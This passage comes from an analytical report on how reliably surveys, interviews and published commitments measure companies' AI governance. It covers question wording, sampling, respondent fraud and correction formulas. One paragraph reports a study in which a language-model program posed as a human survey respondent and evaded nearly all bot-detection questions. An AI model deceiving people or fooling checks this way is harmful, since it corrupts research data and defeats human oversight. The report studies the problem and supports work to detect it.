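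Sponsors can also gain from finding progress, because it suggests that governance pays for itself. EY (2025) announced that companies with more advanced responsible AI measures had better business results. EY (2026) announced in December that organisations with connected controls on their AI agents were more likely to report greater savings. Grant Thornton made both arguments in one report, which warned of a proof gap and also found that 58% of companies with fully integrated AI reported AI-driven revenue growth, compared with 15% of those still piloting it.

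These comparisons don't show that governance caused the better results. A company with fully integrated AI has had more time to earn money from it, and more reason to set up controls, than one that is still experimenting. Grant Thornton describes the two groups in its report as "the same organizations at different stages", but it surveyed each leader only once and did not follow any company from one stage to the next. Its press release says the correlations are not evidence of causation.

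Zapier has a narrower interest. Its report recommends building controls into the tools staff already use and making sure they work with any supplier's AI model. This advice fits the software Zapier sells, and the report ends by inviting readers to speak to one of the company's experts.

The figures may still be accurate, but a sponsor can influence a poll without changing any answers, because it chooses the questions, the companies and the results to emphasise. Admissions that embarrass respondents are some evidence even when they suit the sponsor.

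Agreement between polls by different sponsors is weaker evidence here, because the polls asked different questions and none of the answers confirms another. Intelligibberish compares Grant Thornton's 78% with polls by ISACA, an association for technology governance professionals, and Trend Micro, a security software company, and argues that their consistency makes each number harder to dismiss. In ISACA's poll, 56% could not say how quickly they would shut down AI after an incident. In Trend Micro's, 67% had felt pressure to approve AI that they knew had security problems. A second poll could confirm the 78% only by putting Grant Thornton's question to similar executives, and it would still measure their confidence. Finding out how many companies would fail an audit would require auditing them.

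## How far can survey design change the answer?

There is no official count of the companies that review their AI systems. But government statisticians have asked large random samples of companies the simpler question of whether they use AI at all. Their results show how much the answer can change while companies' behaviour stays the same.

### The Census Bureau's change of wording

The main US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. From September 2023 to October 2025, it asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025, the bureau changed those words to "in any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the share answering yes had climbed gradually to about 10% under the old wording,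 then jumped to 17% under the new one.

Companies taking up AI can explain very little of that jump. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* describes a six-week pause in data collection just before the change, but no other change in method. Allen (2026) calculates in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that adoption had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September. At that pace, six weeks would add less than half a point. Most of the businesses newly counted as adopters already used AI for marketing, accounts or office work and had truthfully answered no to the narrower question.

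The new wording also changed how industries compared. Reported adoption rose by 159% among manufacturers and by 47% in professional services, such as law and accounting. Calculating from Allen's figures, professional firms appeared nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

European statisticians ask an even broader question. They show each firm a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether it uses any of them for any business purpose. On average, the share of European firms that say yes is five times the share that use AI in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that relationship to American firms in early 2025 and predicted that about 34% used AI for some purpose, twice the share the Census Bureau later found with its new question. They suspect that a list reminds people of tools they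 overlook when answering one general question.

The Census Bureau's own data support the idea that respondents differ over what counts as using AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to extra questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 18% of businesses used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks at 23% of businesses. So in at least one business in 20, staff used AI although the business did not report using it in any function.

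A poll on governance leaves much of the interpretation to the respondent. If a pollster asks whether a bank reviews its high-risk AI systems, one executive might count a signature on a form as a review, while another might count only a full set of tests.

### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

Allen compares the Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms using AI at the end of 2025, about 18%, with a figure of 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's monthly survey of business executives. The 78% is the share of workers employed at firms that use AI, not the share of firms that use it.

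Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 employees each and one factory with 910. If only the factory uses AI, 10% of the town's firms have adopted it, but that 10% employs 91% of the town's workers. US employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but employ 27% of workers, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. Large firms are also more likely to use AI.

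The samples differ in the same direction. Firms with at least 250 employees supplied about 2% of the Census Bureau's responses and 27% of the Atlanta Fed's. Allen concludes that sampling and weighting probably account for a considerable share of the gap. Results from Bonney and colleagues and from Allen cover both surveys under both methods of counting, which allows a rough check.

| Survey | Each firm counts once | Firms weighted by number of employees |
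|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 18% | 32% |
| Atlanta Fed | 69% | 78% |

Weighting the Census Bureau's results by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. The larger share of big firms in the Atlanta Fed's sample can't explain the rest, because only 37% of businesses with at least 250 employees reported using AI in spring 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

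Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, and an obvious possibility is the question itself. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as text generation. But text generation alone gives an employment-weighted figure of 54%, still well above 32%, so the longer list doesn't explain the whole difference. Allen suggests that businesses in the Census survey may have taken the question to mean substantial use only. The respondents differed too, since the Atlanta Fed seeks out senior executives, who may know more about their company's AI or be keener to report it.

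Even specialists describe these figures loosely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) presents the Atlanta Fed's result as 78% "of firms", although by Allen's account the share of firms in the sample is 69%. Neither figure measures how many people use AI. In a separate November 2025 survey of individuals, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs.

The same choice of unit affects governance polls. If nearly every company worth more than $1 billion has an AI policy, a large share of the workforce may work for a company with a policy, even if few of the country's businesses have one.

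### Who ends up in the sample

The Census Bureau selects businesses at random, so it knows each one's chance of selection and can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the whole population. Commercial pollsters often use panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys for money. This produces a non-probability sample, meaning one that was not drawn at random from a known population.

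Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared the accuracy of three panels recruited at random with that of three opt-in panels, which people had chosen to join. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave all six panels the same questionnaire, surveying 29,937 American adults in total. The average error was about twice as large in the opt-in panels. Pew studied the general public, so the ratio may not hold for executives, but pollsters who survey executives have fewer people to choose from and less reliable information about who they are.

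Readers often can't judge how well a pollster dealt with this. EY described its 2025 poll of 975 top executives as an anonymous online survey but didn't explain how it found them. Its press release also gives two different sets of dates for the fieldwork.

A random sample has its own weakness, which is that many of the people selected don't answer. The Census survey is voluntary, and Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of around 10% for the period they studied, though that still produced about 117,000 responses. The error that results depends on how much those who answer differ from those who don't:

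error = share who did not answer × (yes rate among those who answered − yes rate among those who did not)

Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 banks whether they review their AI systems, and 100 reply, of which 60 say yes. If 30% of the 900 silent banks also review their systems, the true figure is 33%, not 60%. The regulator knows the size of every bank on its list, so it could adjust for small banks replying less often, but not for banks that threw the letter away because they had no reviews to describe. A pollster that uses a commercial panel may be unable to adjust even for size, because it has no list of all the companies it wants to represent.

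### What one executive can report

Most business surveys rely on a key informant, one person whose answers stand for the whole company. EY's 2025 poll is unusual because it also tested what its respondents knew. It asked executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. Every respondent had some responsibility for AI, and on average they reported that their companies had already put seven of nine responsible AI measures in place.

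An executive who doesn't know which control addresses which risk can sincerely say that the company has suitable controls when it doesn't. But EY decided which answers were right, and it sells advice on these controls. The 12% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many options each question offered. With four options and one correct answer, random guessing would have scored 25%. An executive might also fail a general test but still know whether the company's own reviewers have to sign off each system.

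Executives can report some things very accurately. Yotzov and colleagues compared what British executives said about their companies' sales and employment with the companies' published accounts, and found a very strong relationship. They also found that executives forecast both figures accurately a year ahead. But managers see those figures constantly and plan around them. The bank's chief executive probably knows the number of employees to within a few percent, but may have no idea how many of last year's 40 AI releases went through a review.

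Executives are less reliable when they have to judge an effect instead of recalling a number. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found that the executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than changes in revenue and employment implied. The researchers suggest that the extra output may take time to appear in revenue. If so, the executives noticed real gains early, but a pollster who asked only for their impressions couldn't have known whether the gains were delayed or overestimated.

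One remedy is to offer a "don't know" option. In the Census surveys at the end of 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Without that option, these people have to guess, and an executive asked about a policy that every large company is expected to have will probably guess yes.

That expectation can also affect people who do know the answer, through social desirability bias. Allen thinks this bias may have reversed direction for AI adoption, but says the possibility needs more research. When ChatGPT was new and companies worried about its security, employees had reason to keep quiet about using it, but senior leaders may now feel pressure to present AI as a source of efficiency. Such a reversal would be hard to separate from a real increase in use. The direction is easier to guess for governance, since few executives would want to tell a pollster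 that their company has no control over its AI.

Anonymity may make people more candid, as it may have done in EY's poll. But it also prevents anyone from asking a respondent for evidence later or checking that the respondent was an executive.

### Impostors and fabricated answers

In April 2025, US prosecutors announced charges against eight people over allegedly fabricated survey data. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, in *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*, the scheme involved two American market research companies, Op4G and Slice. Prosecutors allege that senior leaders at Op4G decided in 2014 to increase revenue by fabricating answers. The leaders and their associates allegedly paid people, whom they called "ants", a small fee to pose as genuine respondents. They told the ants how to answer eligibility questions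 and how long to spend on each survey, and encouraged them to hide their locations.

Three of the eight had pleaded guilty by March 2026. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, said in *Third Man Pleads Guilty* that more than $10 million had been billed for tainted work and that false data had generated about 90% of the two companies' revenue in more recent years.

Buyers had little chance of noticing the fraud. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) reports that the companies often mixed real answers with invented ones. Most of their clients were businesses doing ordinary market research, but universities and hospitals bought data too. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, discarded his data from a mindfulness survey and collected them again. The numbers changed slightly but the main findings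 held, so contaminated data don't always lead to a false conclusion. Neither of the prosecutors' announcements mentions a poll on AI governance, but polls of executives depend heavily on screening questions, and the ants had instructions for answering such questions.

Some people lie about themselves to qualify for paid surveys. Langkammer, writing for the Penn Memory Center, describes an experiment in which some groups could take a paid survey only if they met a requirement about flu vaccination, while a control group was paid whether or not its members met it. By comparing the groups, the researchers estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of participants lied to qualify.

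Respondents who lie about who they are distort a survey most when it targets a rare group. Suppose a panel of 10,000 people includes 100 senior executives, and 2% of the other 9,900 are willing to pose as one. The survey would then attract 198 impostors, who would make up about two thirds of the people answering as executives. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, warn that impostors can supply a large proportion of responses when researchers recruit from rare groups, and Yotzov and colleagues cite the study for a figure as high as 80%. Bell and Gift (2022), in *Fraud in Online Surveys*, hired a well-known research firm to reach a specialised group and concluded that more than 81% of the respondents had apparently misrepresented their credentials.

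These are bad cases, and a careful pollster can do much better. The Atlanta Fed phones people to confirm their job and company before admitting them to its survey. It also pays them nothing, which removes the main reason to lie about either. A consultancy that wants 200 executives within a few weeks would struggle to copy this, because executives answer the Atlanta Fed partly to maintain a relationship with the central bank.

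Software can now pose as a human survey respondent. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that used a commercial language model to complete online surveys. Westwood gave it an invented age, income, education and home state, and its later answers were consistent with its earlier ones. It moved the mouse like a person and typed its answers one key at a time, with plausible spelling mistakes. In 6,000 trials of the questions that pollsters use to catch careless or automated respondents, it passed 99.8%. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

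Westwood showed that such a program can work but not how many people use one, and the evidence on that is mixed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, in which fewer than 1% contained text that a person had probably not written. At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16%. Prolific, a company that sells survey samples, paid for the study and built the detection tool. Westwood declined to take part, saying that Prolific had a financial interest and that outside researchers couldn't test the tool.

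Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found higher rates. To learn how often real people fail their tests, they first tested 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. A panel from Qualtrics, a large survey software company, had a rate of 19.6%. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text from elsewhere, so the figures are not a count of machines. The samples were also small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform.

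Both studies found that the choice of platform matters a great deal, which is a problem for readers of governance polls that don't name theirs. Zhang and colleagues' tests sometimes missed programs that had a person's help. Only one program escaped detection every time, and its designer knew the tests in advance and didn't try to beat one of them. The researchers are somewhat reassured that the program cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. But surveys of senior executives usually pay far more than $1, so the same program might be profitable there.

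Human dishonesty may be the bigger problem for now, according to Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, and Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who has studied the integrity of online surveys and was not involved in that study. Either kind of false respondent could inflate the results of a governance poll. Someone who falsely claims to run AI at a large company to get past the screening questions will probably also claim that the company has an AI policy.

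### What a margin of error leaves out

Pollsters often publish a margin of error, which looks like a limit on how wrong the result could be. For a simple random sample of *n* respondents, of whom a share *p* say yes, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 202 companies split evenly between yes and no, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. For a result of 98%, it is about two points. The formula uses only the result and the number of respondents. It measures how much the result would vary if the pollster kept drawing new random samples of the same size and asking the same question in the same way.

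Every problem described so far would recur in each of those samples, whether the wording excludes marketing, companies without an AI policy ignore the invitation, or their executives wrongly say yes. The formula also has no clear meaning for a paid panel, because a paid panel is not a random sample.

A larger sample reduces the margin of sampling error but does not correct these errors. The Census Bureau received about 20,000 responses in each round at the end of 2025, which would give a simple random sample a margin of about half a percentage point, but the change of wording moved the result by seven points. Pew aimed for 5,000 people in each of its samples, enough for a margin of about 1.4 points, but the panels that people had chosen to join were still about twice as inaccurate as the others.

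### Correcting for false answers

If a pollster knew how often respondents answer wrongly, it could correct for that. Besides the false-yes rate, it would need the true-yes rate, which is the share of companies with a practice whose respondent says they have it. The poll's result mixes companies with the practice and companies without it:

observed share = true share × true-yes rate + (1 − true share) × false-yes rate

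Rearranging this gives

true share = (observed share − false-yes rate) / (true-yes rate − false-yes rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how many people have a disease from a test that sometimes gives the wrong result.

Suppose 70% of companies in a poll say they review every high-risk AI system, and the true-yes rate is 95%. The true share then depends on the false-yes rate as follows.

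| Assumed false-yes rate | Implied true share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 60% | 29% |

In the 50% row, about 44 of every 100 companies carry out the reviews, and 42 of those say so. Half of the other 56 also say yes, which adds 28 and brings the total saying yes to 70.

These rates are assumptions, because no poll on AI governance has measured them. If AI reviews had the false-yes rate of about 68% that Rice and Weber found among companies with faulty accounts, the true share in this example would be only 7%.

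The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. A random sample of 500 companies would give the observed 70% a margin of error of about four points. At a false-yes rate of 50%, the margin on the corrected figure grows to about nine points, even if the pollster knows both rates exactly. The formula deals only with wrong answers from genuine respondents and can't account for companies that never replied.

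Very high results are less sensitive to false answers. In an EY poll, 98% of large American companies said they had a formal AI governance policy. If every company with a policy said yes, and half of those without one did too, the true share would still be 96%. For it to be as low as 80%, nine out of ten companies without a policy would have to claim one. So as long as the respondents were who they said they were, most of the companies in that poll probably do have a policy. That doesn't show that their staff follow it, and false yeses could be much more common when companies are asked about that.

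### When a repeated poll can show a trend

A biased survey can still measure change if pollsters repeat it. If executives exaggerate by the same amount every year, the exaggeration won't create a false trend. Yotzov and colleagues report that among UK firms in the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, the share using at least one AI technology rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year. Other surveys would put the level much lower, but the wording probably didn't cause the increase, since the firms answered the same questions both times.

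The formula supports this reply if both rates stay constant. The observed share then moves in the same direction as the true share, but by less. With a true-yes rate of 95% and a false-yes rate of 50%, a real rise of 10 percentage points appears in the poll as a rise of only 4.5 points, so a repeated poll could understate real progress.

Two polls can't reliably show how companies' behavior has changed if anything else changes between them. A change in wording is the easiest to spot. The Census Bureau changed its wording between October and November, and anyone who compared the two figures would conclude that AI use had grown by about 70% within weeks. Changes in the sample are harder to spot. A consultancy might poll technology companies one year and large listed companies the next, or move to a survey platform with more impostors. Zhang and colleagues warn that even on the same platform,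 data quality may change as AI tools improve.

The false-yes rate can also rise without any change in the poll. As customers and lawmakers come to expect companies to review their AI systems, it becomes more embarrassing to admit that a company doesn't. Suppose the true share stays at 44% while the false-yes rate rises from 50% to 60%. The poll's result would rise from 70% to about 75%, and the pollster would report progress even though no more companies were reviewing their systems.

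## What do the people who do this work inside firms report?

Most polls on AI governance ask senior executives short questions. Other researchers have talked at length to the engineers, designers and ethics staff who are supposed to carry out their companies' policies. These people can explain how a review goes wrong, which a yes-or-no question can't capture. They also gain less than executives do from making the company look good, though they may risk their jobs by criticizing it.

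### A review of 161 studies

Deng and colleagues collected peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, all published between 2018 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases by keyword, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. In databases that returned too many results, they checked only the first 300 for each search. They ended up with 161 papers, more than half of them from 2023 and 2024.

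| Method | Number of studies | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people as they work | 3 | Not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not given |

Researchers mostly asked people about their work and hardly ever watched them do it. Auditors consider asking people the weakest way to test a control. Only two studies were controlled experiments, so there is also little evidence on whether any particular tool or procedure improves results.

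Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written papers that met its criteria. One of them, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote Microsoft's report on Fairlearn, a toolkit for checking whether a model treats groups of people fairly. The review counts wider use of such toolkits as progress. These ties give the authors some reason to see improvement, but they report that almost every paper found companies giving this work too little support.

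### What has improved

Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found that developers did not think of fairness as part of their job. Some developers discovered biases by accident, and others began informal checks after a chat with a colleague. Since 2023, researchers have described companies with specialist staff, regular fairness tests, mandatory checklists and internal audits. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

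Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is some of the best evidence of change, because most of the other evidence compares different people at different times, so some of the apparent progress could come from a change in who took part. Deng and colleagues also cite surveys in which staff agreed that their company had policies on responsible AI, but as with the consultancy polls, nobody checked the answers.

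Companies seem to have made less progress in some industries where the law already prohibits discrimination. A few studies of finance, healthcare and personnel management found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the right expertise. For example, a bank might require a review of its credit model but assign a reviewer who doesn't know how to test it for discrimination.

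### Training, support and tools

More than 120 of the 161 papers found that people often lacked the knowledge or training for this work, even when it was their job. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some of the results to argue their model was fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although other details can still reveal it. These are cases of means-ends decoupling, and the companies could truthfully have told a pollster that they test for fairness.

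More than 120 papers also reported that companies give this work lower priority than building and launching products. The teams that do it are short of staff and have to finish their checks by deadlines that product teams set. In several studies, managers resisted checks that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even more trouble finding the time and money.

More than 100 papers report that the tools often don't fit the work either. Many policies and guidelines are too general to help an engineer decide what to do. Most tools test what a finished model produces, but many problems begin earlier, when a team decides what the model should predict and which data to use. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a separate literature review, similarly concludes that the barriers are systemic while existing technical approaches are narrow. A better toolkit won't help reviewers much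 if their company gives them only two days before a launch.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied how these pressures affect people whose job is to make AI products more ethical. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Colleagues were generally friendly to the ethics workers and said they wanted to help, but trouble usually started when a recommendation threatened to delay a product.

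Launches took priority because product managers controlled the time and money. An ethics worker who wanted new data for a biased model often had to persuade the product team to pay for it. Teams also tended to ask for advice only after they had trained the model, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline. Ethics workers had better experiences when teams consulted them at the design stage.

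Ethics work also fit poorly with the metrics companies use to judge performance, such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing activity down. He never saw evidence that strong. When ethics workers offered engineers a toolkit for testing fairness, some asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, but often there was no agreed answer.

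Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, made things worse. Few ethics workers could require anyone to do anything, so they relied on colleagues they knew, and a reorganisation could suddenly break up those relationships.

Ethics workers took personal risks when they objected to a launch. One had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to have to raise the alarm about a faulty product, with nothing to protect him if he did. A small minority of participants described a more formal process, in which product teams had to assess a product's likely effects early on and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly liked it.

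Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who did not work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface". Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The director's answer shows how a senior person could mislead a pollster without meaning to. The researchers later contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, though six people are far too few to estimate how common this lack of awareness is.

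### How staff win changes without authority

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Some of the companies had formal release procedures by then. Product teams had to document risks and test results, and named people had to approve each stage. Some participants said senior leaders read these documents closely and questioned results that looked cherry-picked.

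Formal procedures gave ethics staff more influence but often left the final decision with the product team. At one company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, an ethics team had three months to work on a product before a major launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One team added a fairness measure to the system its company used to compare product versions, but found it harder to get anyone to act on the results.

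Ethics staff most often succeeded by making their concern look like a problem the company already cared about:

- They appealed to the law, which was the most effective argument. One participant said that if a single lawyer called a change a legal requirement, this would override any amount of disagreement from executives.
- They presented the problem as a fault in the product. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people is less useful to customers, so fixing it also helps sales.
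- They used a crisis, such as bad publicity or a tense election, when companies temporarily gave them more control. A quick fix made in a crisis sometimes grew into a permanent project.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version that a company can release. One manager said there was "virtually no way" to start work on a problem if it carried no legal risk and fixing it would clearly make the product perform worse. Work on problems that affected few users was also hard to justify. One engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team objected that such a small part of the platform would not affect its main targets.

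Using the law as an argument also had drawbacks. One participant's team moved from helping users understand AI systems to legal compliance, and the participant felt that the team now served the company and its regulators rather than the people using the products. A company may also choose a fix that mainly protects itself. For example, blocking all outputs that mention certain groups reduces insults about them, but it also stops the system from mentioning them at all.

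At the bank, a reviewer could probably get a credit model changed by showing that it breaks discrimination law. But they might struggle to get rejected applicants a clearer explanation that no law requires, even if the bank's own principles promise transparency. The bank would then follow its policy only where doing so is also required by law or serves its commercial interests.

### Which findings the 2026 review confirms

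The review strongly supports the finding that launches take priority. It also confirms that staff use regulation to win support, and finds that companies sometimes act on laws before they take effect. Like Ahlawat and colleagues, practitioners in many of the 161 studies worried that profit-based arguments lead to superficial compliance.

This confirmation is only partly independent, because Ali and colleagues' paper is one of the 161 in the review. Ahlawat and colleagues' paper is not in the review, so its agreement with the review's findings is more informative. But few people do this kind of work, and some may have taken part in several studies.

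The review gives less support for the other two obstacles Ali and colleagues found. It describes staff struggling to choose and interpret fairness measures, and says generative AI has made this harder because its possible outputs are so varied. That fits the complaint that ethics is hard to measure. The review does not list reorganisations among the main barriers, although it describes some specialist jobs as insecure.

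Later studies describe roles and procedures that make Ali and colleagues' account of mostly informal work seem somewhat out of date. But staff may still lack the power to use them. According to the review, boards set up to examine a company's algorithms are still relatively rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

### How far to trust interviews

Interviews are useful for showing how a policy fails. A survey might show that a company reviews its AI systems, while an interviewee can explain that the reviewer sees each model a week before launch and can't delay the launch. A pollster could use that account to write a better question, such as how many days before launch the reviewer sees the model.

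They are much worse at showing how common a failure is. About three quarters of the papers in the review mention a lack of organisational support, but this doesn't mean that three quarters of companies have the problem. Suppose only 5% of practitioners had experienced it, and each study interviewed 27 practitioners chosen at random. The chance that a study would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^27 ≈ 75%

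Even at a rate of 5%, this problem would appear in three quarters of the papers if researchers reported every problem that anyone mentioned. In practice, researchers look for themes that come up repeatedly, so the problem is probably much more common than 5%, but we can't work out how much more common from the number of papers.

The people who agree to an interview may also be unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because they had signed confidentiality agreements or company lawyers had advised them not to take part, so the most secretive companies may be underrepresented. People who left after a dispute may be especially willing to talk, which would make companies look worse. Ahlawat and colleagues included people who had done this work within the previous three years, and several had been laid off.

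Volunteers may also be unusually committed to the work, which could make companies look better. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; RAI stands for responsible AI) gives some evidence of this. Its researchers worked with one technology organisation in 2023 and sat in on three meetings of its governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but concluded from these observations that the more pressing problem was that many staff felt little connection to these tools or resisted using them. If they had interviewed only enthusiasts, they might have kept to their plan and improved forms that other staff would ignore.

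Ethics staff also have their own interests. They would benefit if their company accepted that it needed a larger ethics team with more authority, much as a consultancy benefits when a poll finds weak governance. Product managers might say that some recommendations were impractical or had no clear priority, but little of this evidence comes from them. Researchers could test both accounts against launch records, which would show when reviewers raised a problem and what happened next.

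The review also leaves out much of the industry. Only nine of its papers included participants from Asia, and most studied older AI systems that predict or classify, rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for more research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier developer may give its safety staff more authority than an ordinary technology company does, or it may give them less because it is racing to release new models.

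### The objection to the word "gap"

Researchers have long described these problems as a gap between principles and practice. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) offers five explanations for the gap, including a divide between disciplines and an overabundance of tools, and proposes impact assessments as a way to close it. *The Gaps that Never Were* (Ruster and Davis, 2025) questions the metaphor, arguing that it led people to build toolkits, guidelines and frameworks as "bridges", yet the problem persisted.

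Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that people work out what a principle requires as they deal with particular data, users and technical problems, rather than applying or failing to apply a fixed meaning. They interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, including police, charity workers, researchers and technology developers. The interviewees broadly shared a commitment to tackling exploitation, so a lack of concern can't easily explain their disagreements.

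Two participants, for example, disagreed sharply about what privacy means, though both could have signed a statement of principles that promised to respect it. One, whose organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims, assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore requires no account, does not collect IP addresses and has a quick-exit button. The other, an investigator who works with data from the dark web, thought privacy meant protecting the data already in hand, and was willing to use whatever data might expose exploitation.

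Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four stages at which an ethical concern can be lost. First, people may not notice it. Second, they may decide that something else matters more. Third, they may want to act but lack the authority or money, or they may pass the responsibility to someone else. Fourth, developers may build only part of the solution into the system, or the organisation may later abandon it. Distinguishing these stages is useful because they need different remedies. For example, ethics training might help people notice a problem, but it won't give them the authority to delay a launch.

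The objection works better for broad principles than for specific rules. The bank's staff may reasonably disagree about what it means to treat loan applicants fairly, and their understanding may improve as they examine the data. But if the bank promises to review every high-risk system before release and then releases two without a review, it has broken its promise, whatever its staff think fairness means. A company could also abuse the idea that principles develop through practice by redefining each principle to match what it already does. To guard against this, the University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* suggests checking whether people can reverse the narrowing that happens when they put a principle to use, and whether they respond when outsiders complain.

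Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed only 14 people, relied on what those people told them, and studied a field in which many organisations exist to serve a social purpose. Their interviews can't show how often a bank or a software company loses sight of its principles.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify a kind of good practice that an audit might miss. One team was building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation and considered collecting photographs to tell people with similar names apart. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided against it because photographs could put workers at too much risk. An examiner who looked only at the finished tool would find no photographs and no sign that anyone had considered them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend that developers record which options they rejected and why.

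## Do frontier developers keep the promises they publish?

Few researchers have interviewed safety staff at frontier developers. But these companies publish many of their promises, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies later publish and do. This comparison shows few clear breaches, largely because many of the promises are hard to break or easy to change.

### The commitments to the White House

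In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, protect the models' weights from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The White House set up no way of checking whether the companies kept these promises.

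In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company scored a point for each indicator it met, according to documents it had published by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and other outside evidence, so a company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

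Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team then settled the rest by discussion. Some of the 75.6% agreement could be chance, since two people who each said yes to half of the questions at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. With this much disagreement, small differences between companies' scores mean little.

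OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, one indicator ahead of Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored 13%, and the average was just over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies.

The members may take the commitments more seriously, or they may just publish more. Even a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may already have been doing what it promised.

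A company could also dispute its score by arguing that the commitments didn't cover its models. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, whether or not the commitments covered it.

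### What a zero and a full mark mean

A company could keep a commitment and still score zero, because a zero means a lack of public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

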